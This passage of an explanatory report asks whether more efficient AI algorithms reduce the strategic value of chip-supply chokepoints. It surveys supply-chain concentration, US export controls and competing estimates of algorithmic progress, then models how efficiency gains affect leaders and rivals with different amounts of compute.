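# Would more efficient AI algorithms make control of chip supply less valuable to states?

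## What are chip chokepoints, and why might better algorithms weaken them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips. At several steps in the supply chain for the most advanced of these chips, a single company or country does nearly all the work. Analysts call a step a chokepoint when one or a few suppliers control it and buyers cannot soon replace them. Governments compete over chokepoints partly to supply their own companies and armed forces and partly to deny chips to rivals. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims, makes most of these chips, so the trade in them can affect the risk of war.

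AI developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. If they need fewer chips, control over the chip supply may be worth less to a state, and the rivalry may ease. This inference is plausible but involves several steps, and some analysts expect better algorithms to make chips more valuable.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing work available for AI. Analysts count it in arithmetic operations or in chips of a standard type. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, uses the H100 as its standard. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.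 These conversions use the chips' specified peak performance, which chips may not reach in use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026.

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training creates a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Inference runs the finished model for its users. A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but every question a user asks adds to the cost of inference. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) stresses that inference runs continuously and that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, produce far more output than earlier models. Nvidia benefits from this message because it sells the chips, but longer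 outputs do take more computation.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a given amount of compute yields. It rises when researchers find a better model design or training procedure and reach the same result with fewer operations. A simple formula ties it to chips:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a developer that needed 10,000 chips for a training run can produce an equally good model in the same time with 1,000. Or it can keep all 10,000 and train as if it had 100,000 under the old methods. Much of the disagreement about chokepoints is over which option developers and governments will choose.

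### From design software to the data centre

Nvidia designs data-centre processors but owns no chip factories. In its annual filing to American regulators, NVIDIA (2026) lists outside suppliers for every stage of manufacture and describes its supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia, though expanding into the United States and Latin America. To compare how concentrated the stages are, the economist Piyush Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the scores as of July 2026.

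Chip production starts with design, and engineers need specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, hold 74 per cent of the market for that software, giving it a concentration score of 2,030. Estimates of concentration in chip design itself vary with what is counted. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, as these processors are known. A summary of Epoch's January 2026 estimate, *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), puts Nvidia at a little over 60 per cent of total AI computing power, with Google and Amazon making up most of the rest. The difference probably reflects the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which a count of chips on the open market would miss. But rival designs do little to weaken the chokepoints later in the supply chain if they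 need the same factories.

The factory needs a lithography machine, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, so this step scores 10,000. The newest model costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). ASML relies on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf and can raise output only gradually, according to heise's *Lithography systems*.

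China's efforts show how hard ASML is to replace. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, Chinese toolmakers planned about five deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type, for 2026, compared with ASML's 130 a year, and the country's EUV prototype had produced no chips. Analysts at the bank UBS expect no viable Chinese alternative to EUV within a decade, though they think China could make DUV machines in volume in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

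Taiwan is important in fabrication, the making of the chip itself. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) builds chips to other firms' designs, and Nvidia buys its wafers from TSMC and from Samsung of South Korea. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92 per cent, where leading-edge logic means the newest generations of chips that calculate rather than store data. This often-quoted figure may be out of date, because Akimitsu credits it to a 2021 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the frontier of manufacturing has moved since. Intel and Samsung each had a product of the newest generation, the so-called 2-nanometre class, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while the first TSMC-made device was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). However,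 those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and production of AI chips is still concentrated at TSMC.

More recent figures point to rising dependence. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), TSMC took 72.5 per cent of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for SMIC of China. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) called the share a record. It covers chips of every kind, including those that drive television screens, so it is only a rough guide to TSMC's share of the most advanced chips. On those, TrendForce reported that demand for AI processors kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines fully booked. In October, Chen's *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026) cited supply-chain sources who said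 the company has grown more explicit about the bargaining power this gives it.

Processors need data delivered quickly, so Nvidia buys high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Only three firms make it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 per cent of revenue, Samsung 33 and the American firm Micron 18, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Those shares give a concentration index of about 3,900, slightly below the 4,174 that Akimitsu calculated from 2025 data. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (Kwon, 2026) reported that by October the investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, with sales of $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion. This contest matters less to a state worried about supply than to investors, because both leaders are South Korean.

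Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a common base so that they work as one unit. Nvidia uses TSMC's version, CoWoS, and Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this advanced packaging at roughly 90 per cent, a concentration score of 8,100. A chip designer that bought wafers from Samsung or Intel would therefore still depend on TSMC unless another company could package them.

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the finished products, which go to data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to a separate Epoch AI estimate, Google held the most because of the chips it designs itself. Electricity limits data centres more than any single supplier does. Akimitsu notes that a typical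 new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. Every stage of the supply chain also depends on refined minerals, several of which come mostly from China.

Akimitsu's scores rise along the supply chain from the user back towards the raw material. Usage of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) scores only about 1,150, and cloud computing scores 1,410. Firms therefore compete actively for customers, though nearly all of them depend on the same few factories.

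### What a state gains from control

The strategic value of a resource is what a state gains by holding it plus what a rival loses when it cannot get it. States therefore try to secure supply, so that their own economy and military have chips whatever happens abroad, and to practice denial by keeping chips, or the machines that make them, from an adversary.

Saif Khan set out both aims in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), an influential CSET brief written before the American controls on AI chips began. Khan worried that American firms without their own factories, such as Nvidia and AMD, would be unable to produce the most advanced chips if a crisis cut them off from foreign factories. To deny China chips selectively, Khan proposed that Washington and its allies withhold the advanced machines, materials and software that China would need to build its own leading-edge factories.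 China would then have to keep importing chips, and the allies could refuse them to military and surveillance users while allowing most commercial sales. Under this plan, a chokepoint is valuable mostly because it gives the allies the option of cutting off supply.

American policy later went further. According to Nvidia's filing, the US government imposed licence requirements in August 2022 on exports of the company's A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, and in October 2023 extended them to everything above certain performance thresholds and to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

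Akimitsu also argues that losing supply is a greater danger than higher prices. When an input's price goes up, the cost of the product rises roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal refined almost entirely in China, makes up a negligible share of the cost of a chip, so even a steep rise in its price has little effect. But a chipmaker that cannot get any gallium cannot make the chip. Similarly, an algorithm that cuts the chips needed for a task by 90 per cent makes a stockpile last ten times as long and a shortage easier to get through, but it does not help a developer who has no chips.

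Better algorithms could weaken denial by letting a rival do more with the few chips it has. Securing a state's own supply could still become more important, because the more a state uses AI, the more an interruption would harm it.

### The argument and its four links

The argument that better algorithms would reduce rivalry between states has four steps. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for training, so chips matter less to a state's power. States then do less to secure chips or deny them to others, which makes conflict over Taiwan and critical minerals less likely. Each step has its own evidence and can be false even if the earlier steps are true.

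More efficient algorithms, by definition, let developers reach the same result with fewer chips, but developers have seldom kept the result fixed. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the compute used in training has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era, while algorithms were also improving. The summary of Epoch's figures says the world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022. Efficiency gains have therefore not been enough to shrink demand for chips, though purchases might have grown even faster without them.

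Chips could matter just as much even if training runs got smaller, because inference may use the chips that training no longer needs. A state may also care more about its lead than about reaching a fixed level of ability, and if every chip does ten times the work, the state with more chips can still produce more. The claim that better algorithms weaken chokepoints is strongest for a government that wants one particular capability, needs only a modest number of chips to get it, and does not need to stay ahead.

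Governments may not adjust their policies when the value of chips for AI changes, because they also care about chips for other reasons. Khan's list of technologies that benefit from state-of-the-art chips includes 5G networks, autonomous drones, cryptography, hypersonic weapons and nuclear weapons, and training language models more efficiently would not affect most of these. Governments also act on forecasts, and a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power in ten years may keep a chokepoint however much efficiency improves.

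The last step, from policy to peace, is the most doubtful, because it is unclear whether the effect would be to make peace more or less likely. China's claim to Taiwan is older than the chip industry. Some analysts also believe that the world's need for Taiwan's chips deters an attack on the island, an idea known as the silicon shield. If they are right, Taiwan would be less safe if chips mattered less. Minerals pose a different difficulty, because AI is only one of their many uses.

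If each of the four claims had, say, a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 24 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, but someone who finds each step fairly likely should still doubt the conclusion, unless efficiency lowers the risk by some other route.

One view is that more efficient algorithms make control of chip supply less valuable, because cheaper training lets more countries reach a useful level of AI with the chips they can get. This view spread in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained at low cost. The opposite view is that control becomes more valuable, because efficiency makes each chip more productive and AI cheaper to use, and demand grows by more than the savings. Chip companies tend to take this view, and they have an interest in its being true. A third view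 is that the effect depends on the state and how it uses chips. A country trying to catch up in training may need the chokepoints less, while one that serves AI to hundreds of millions of people, or wants to stay ahead, may need them more. Marciniak (2026) comes close to this view in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, arguing that cheaper inference, smaller models and freely downloadable models lower some barriers to entry, but that developers who want to train and run systems at scale still depend on advanced chips.

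## How fast is algorithmic efficiency rising, and who can use the gains?

More efficient algorithms can reduce the leverage a state gets from controlling chip supply only as fast as they cut the compute needed for training, and only over developers who can use the new methods. Estimates of the annual cut range from a factor of about 1.6 to a factor of 60. Some of that spread is noise, but researchers also measured different things, and the highest and lowest figures describe developers in very different positions.

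### Measuring against a fixed level of performance

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it. If one model needed 9 × 10²³ operations in 2022 and another reached the same score with 3 × 10²³ in 2023, efficiency tripled between those years. An algorithm's compute-equivalent gain over another is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same level of performance.

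The usual baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard collections of English text. Their measure of performance was loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Earlier experiments had shown that loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow:

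loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also assumed that better algorithms make a model perform as if N and D were larger than they are, by a factor that grows by a constant percentage each year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth of "effective" N and D gives the growth of effective compute.

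By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, which most writers round to three, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Growth in physical compute improved language models more than algorithms did over the period.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this approach treats every developer in a given year as having equally good algorithms. In practice some are ahead, and developers decide how much compute to spend after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods use less data because they need less, a statistician who cannot see whose methods are better will underestimate how much extra data helps and attribute too much of the progress to the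 passage of time. Controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Their rate of progress is divided by β, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that they overstated it about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years. Whitfill treats the figure as tentative, because the two values of β could differ for other reasons, and the bias would run the other way if the developers with the best methods also used the most data. Anson Ho, the baseline study's lead author, has called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

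### Catch-up progress since 2023

A much higher estimate appeared in December 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a study by Scher (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher studied how quickly developers match a capability that someone else has already reached. The study combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released between March 2023 and September 2025 with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). At every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in required compute.

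The slopes ranged from 2 times a year at one score to nearly 30,000 times at another. Scher combined them using weights chosen by judgement, which gave 57 times a year, rounded to 60. The median was 16. The higher figure depends heavily on one score level, 45, where the slope is steepest. Without that level, the same weights give about 25 times a year. The line there starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less. Scher concedes that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

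A critic in the comments under the post blamed the high result on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Scher reran the analysis without them, which lowered one estimate from 57 times to 44 and left the other at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but kept others, such as that later models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the benchmarks. Scher's forecast for the following year was more cautious than the headline result, at 20 times with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and Scher expected some developer to match it with about 1.9 × 10²³ by the end of September 2026. The critic forecast 3 × 10²³, a thirteenfold fall, so by the end the two disagreed much less about the future than about the method.

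Between the baseline and Scher's figures lies an estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly, so they combined 38 of them into a single scale covering 179 models. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F and the quality b of its algorithms:

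capability = k × log F + b

To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had built with the same methods. Averaging three such families gave k = 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k came from only twelve models. Taking k from a single family instead of the average gives a factor of 4, 5 or 20 a year, and the full range is 1 to 50. They also tried a method close to Scher's, which gave a median factor of about 10, but they considered it unreliable.

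### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about which stages of training to include. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge dataset. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and reward it for solving problems correctly. The 2024 baseline covers only pre-training. Scher's benchmark scores reflect the benefits of both stages, but the compute figures mostly leave out post-training. Scher estimates that it used under 10 per cent of total compute for most of the models. The figures also leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its predecessor Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because its answers were much longer.

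The difference between catching up and leading is larger. A developer that is catching up knows that the result is possible, can read about some of the methods and can often train on the leader's output. In this last technique, called distillation, a smaller model learns from examples produced by a larger one. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance for about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models because they wanted to know how capability depends on a model's own training run. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones.

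For a state that wants to know how soon a rival could match today's models, Scher's choice is better, provided the rival has access to the leader's output. Leaders can restrict that access, and Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off employees of its competitor OpenAI from its Claude models. Distillation also helps very little with a capability that nobody has yet reached.

Ho reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, and also finds the rate puzzling because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10-fold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough for that.

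### Gains that appear only at scale

The 2024 baseline implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions by rebuilding older methods and testing them against newer ones.

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, in which a researcher swaps one component of a model for its older version, retrains the model and measures how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They tested several refinements, including the way a model keeps track of word order and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Most gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including a switch to a new basic design, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate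 gains. They then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates for three changes they had not tested: a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text (2 times), better data (3 times) and better ways of splitting text into units (1.6 times). The total is about 76 times, or 1.5 times a year over eleven years, which leaves a factor of about 290 in the historical gain unaccounted for.

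Gundlach and colleagues found most of it by changing the size of the training runs. Before 2017, the leading design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word after another. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, compares all the words in a passage at once, and almost every current language model uses it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The part of the loss above the floor E fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer, where C is training compute. At these rates, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to match the improvement a Transformer gets from 10 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. It was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one, and they calculate that it was about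 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

By contrast, an early-style Transformer had an exponent of −0.089, nearly the same as the modern one's, so refinements to the Transformer since 2017 multiply efficiency by about the same factor at any size.

The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending extra compute mainly on larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, using a model named Chinchilla, showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones.

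Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that size, moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and all the other changes 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, which give their full benefit only in large runs, together account for about 1,300-fold. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare shares on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain (log 1,300 / log 3,360 = 0.88). The 22,000-fold baseline is about 6.5 times the reconstructed total.

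This account rests on tiny models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older chips. The LSTM runs stopped around 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curve by about five powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, while keeping the curves at their measured values at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in these tests, so the finding that scale matters is more reliable than any particular multiple. Better LSTM settings might also narrow the gap, because nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out post-training.

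Later work suggests that 88 per cent may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain. But *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both papers, the gain grows as runs get larger. Forethought also suspects that rewarding models for correct answers works poorly below a certain size, though no one has measured this cleanly.

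Past trends in algorithmic efficiency are a doubtful guide because the gains from some algorithms depend on scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63 per cent in efficiency a year when measured against the LSTM, but only an initial doubling when measured against an ordinary Transformer, assuming that mixture-of-experts doubles efficiency at every size. The yearly gains would then come from developers buying more chips and so getting more out of old inventions. If this describes much of the historical record, a government that held a rival's compute fixed would also slow the rival's efficiency gains.

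### What developers with little compute can expect

Experiments also show slow progress in small training runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. When they measured both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. They give several reasons why this is below the usual threefold figure, including that many gains appear only in larger runs and that they tested only one choice of method and dataset for each year.

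A cheap reproduction of GPT-2 implies a similar rate. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and the open project nanochat now matches it for $73. The essay attributes roughly sixfold of this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware. The remaining hundredfold, spread over seven years, amounts to about 1.9 times a year from better algorithms, data and programming. The two prices are real, but the split is a guess by a writer who has never trained a language model.

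Most of what small developers gain therefore seems to come from data, much of which anyone can download. The largest gains go to those with more chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, supports the same conclusion with a review of well-documented model families and tests on a model of 165 million parameters. Three refinements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, while changes that need large amounts of compute, above all the Transformer, gave 10- to 50-fold or more. Another such change is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that were not short of memory, so its value became clear only as models grew.

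"Small" in these experiments means much smaller than anything a national AI programme would attempt. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took nearly 300 times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues assume for a notable model of 2023. At that size the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is already very large, though on the fitted curves it keeps growing with more compute. Being unable to use the gains is mainly a problem for universities, small firms and countries with few chips. The penalty is milder for a large developer with a tenth of its rival's compute. On the fitted curves, its gain from using a Transformer instead of an LSTM is about 2.4 times smaller than its rival's.

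### How much compute the search for better algorithms uses

A state might still depend on imported chips to discover new methods, even if those methods later reduced its need for chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Google's researchers developed the Transformer on a single machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but testing some of them required many chips at once.

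Barnett estimates that a strict cap, set at either the compute that trained GPT-2 or eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations on the list. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow rival states' algorithmic progress. However, the compute used per innovation is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, still a trivial share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world.

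Josephson, by contrast, expects export controls to slow the discovery of the most valuable methods. The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can recognise a good idea in a small experiment. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about self-improving AI, thinks they can often extrapolate from small experiments, and notes that progress did not slow as frontier-scale experiments became rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

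Barnett's figures also count only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts, later tests at full size and everything that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. They are good evidence that a state under export controls can keep inventing methods, but weaker evidence that it can pick out the few that will matter in its largest models. For example, eight chips were enough to invent the Transformer, but most of its value came from much larger runs.

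### The race between efficiency and larger training runs

Leading developers keep using more compute even as algorithms become more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The number of years needed to cut a model's training compute tenfold is log 10 divided by the log of the yearly efficiency gain. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today will need 1,000 in about 2.1 years, assuming the same training time. The table compares the estimates and shows how much frontier training compute would grow over the same period if its trend held.

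| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Time for a tenfold cut | Growth of frontier training compute in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, small runs | 5.1 years | about 3,700-fold |
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training, rounded | 2.1 years | 29-fold |
| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues, leading models | 15 months | 8-fold |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 12 months | 5-fold |
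| 16 times | Scher, median for catch-up | 10 months | 3.8-fold |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted mean for catch-up | under 7 months | 2.5-fold |

How long an export control delays a country depends heavily on which estimate of the rate is right. Suppose a control leaves a country with a tenth of the chips it would need to train a certain model. The control delays that model by ten months if Scher's median is right, and by a little over two years if the older baseline is right. A developer confined to very small runs might wait five years. These delays assume that the country's stock of chips and the model it aims to train stay the same.

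A developer at the frontier keeps aiming for more capable models, so its chip needs have not fallen. If efficiency triples and compute grows fivefold in a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, but the developer still needs five times as much physical compute. Better chips and longer training runs supply part of that increase, but Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year.

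The fivefold trend is an average, and individual models can depart from it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it did more post-training on a smaller model. In September 2025, Epoch's analysts predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute again.

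## Does cheaper training shrink the advantage of having more chips?

Cheaper training helps the leading developer as well as those behind it. A more efficient algorithm lets a developer with few chips build a model that only the richest developers could afford a year earlier, but it also lets the richest build a better one. Whether the leader's extra chips lose value depends on how much a better model is worth once others have a good one.

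### One curve and two effects

The usual starting point is a simple model from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They describe training as two conversions. Money buys compute, at a rate that depends on hardware, and compute yields performance, at a rate that depends on algorithms:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Here i is the amount a developer invests, b is its compute budget in operations, and p is performance, a directly measurable quantity such as a model's error on test data. Combining the two conversions gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), a curve on which performance rises with investment. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the curve shifts up, so the same investment gives higher performance each year.

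Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same investment produces better performance, which benefits every developer, including the leader. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe introduced both terms in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which was about data instead of compute. They asked whether algorithms that learn from fewer examples would let small firms catch up with data-rich ones, and concluded that this was only partly true.

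Pilz and colleagues compare three developers: a large investor at the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. They consider a capability that appears once performance passes a certain level, which at first none of the three can reach. One efficiency gain brings it within reach of the large investor, a second brings it within reach of the firm, and a third brings it within reach of the individual. By then the large investor has capabilities that the others lack. The order never changes, because if performance rises with spending in the same way for everyone, whoever spends more does better, however efficient training becomes.

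This version assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later drop all three assumptions. Large investors have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. Even with constant spending, the size of the leader's advantage and whether it matters depend on the shape of the curve.

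### Two rivals with 74 and 15 units of compute

Suppose that one state has 74 units of compute and its rival has 15, roughly the proportions that some estimates give for the United States and China, and that each uses all of it for one training run. Suppose also that performance is the logarithm of effective compute, so that every doubling adds the same amount. This assumption fits the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues well. The first state then starts with a performance of ln 74 = 4.30 and its rival with ln 15 = 2.71, a gap of 1.60.

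Suppose a new algorithm triples efficiency for both rivals, giving them 222 and 45 units of effective compute. Each rival's performance rises by ln 3, or 1.10, so the gap is still 1.60. But if some capability needs 40 units, the smaller rival now gains it. If another capability needs 200 units, only the larger rival gains it.

In this example, the new algorithm does not change how much performance an extra unit of compute adds, because the slope of ln(a × C) is 1/C whatever the value of a. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* argued in early 2025 that efficiency gains make compute more important, partly because the leading American companies can apply the same gains to much larger clusters of chips. The performance effect alone does not support that conclusion. When a gain multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor, the gap in model value between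 larger and smaller clusters widens only if value curves upwards when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The gap stays the same if the plot is a straight line and narrows if the plot flattens.

The efficiency gain may also be larger for the rival with more compute. Suppose the gain is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.1. If the smaller rival's efficiency still triples, the larger rival's grows about 3.5-fold, giving it 260 units of effective compute. The ratio between them rises from 4.9 to 5.8 (4.93 to the power 1.1), and the gap in performance from 1.60 to 1.76.

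An exponent of 0.1 is small by historical standards. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the LSTM and the Transformer imply an exponent of about 0.39, which would raise the ratio to about 9 with the LSTM as the baseline. With the Transformer as the baseline, the ratio is still 4.9. The wider ratio matters only if the performance gained from each doubling of LSTM compute is still worth as much as it used to be.

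| Case | Larger rival's effective compute | Smaller rival's effective compute | Ratio | Gap in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any gain | 74 | 15 | 4.9 | 1.60 |
| Both gain threefold | 222 | 45 | 4.9 | 1.60 |
| Gain grows as compute to the power 0.1 | 260 | 45 | 5.8 | 1.76 |
| Larger rival keeps a threefold gain secret | 222 | 15 | 14.8 | 2.69 |
| Smaller rival gains sixfold, larger threefold | 222 | 90 | 2.5 | 0.90 |

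### At the frontier and below it

Data on real models show both effects. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to estimate how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, came from training compute, methods shared across the field, and the developer's own methods.

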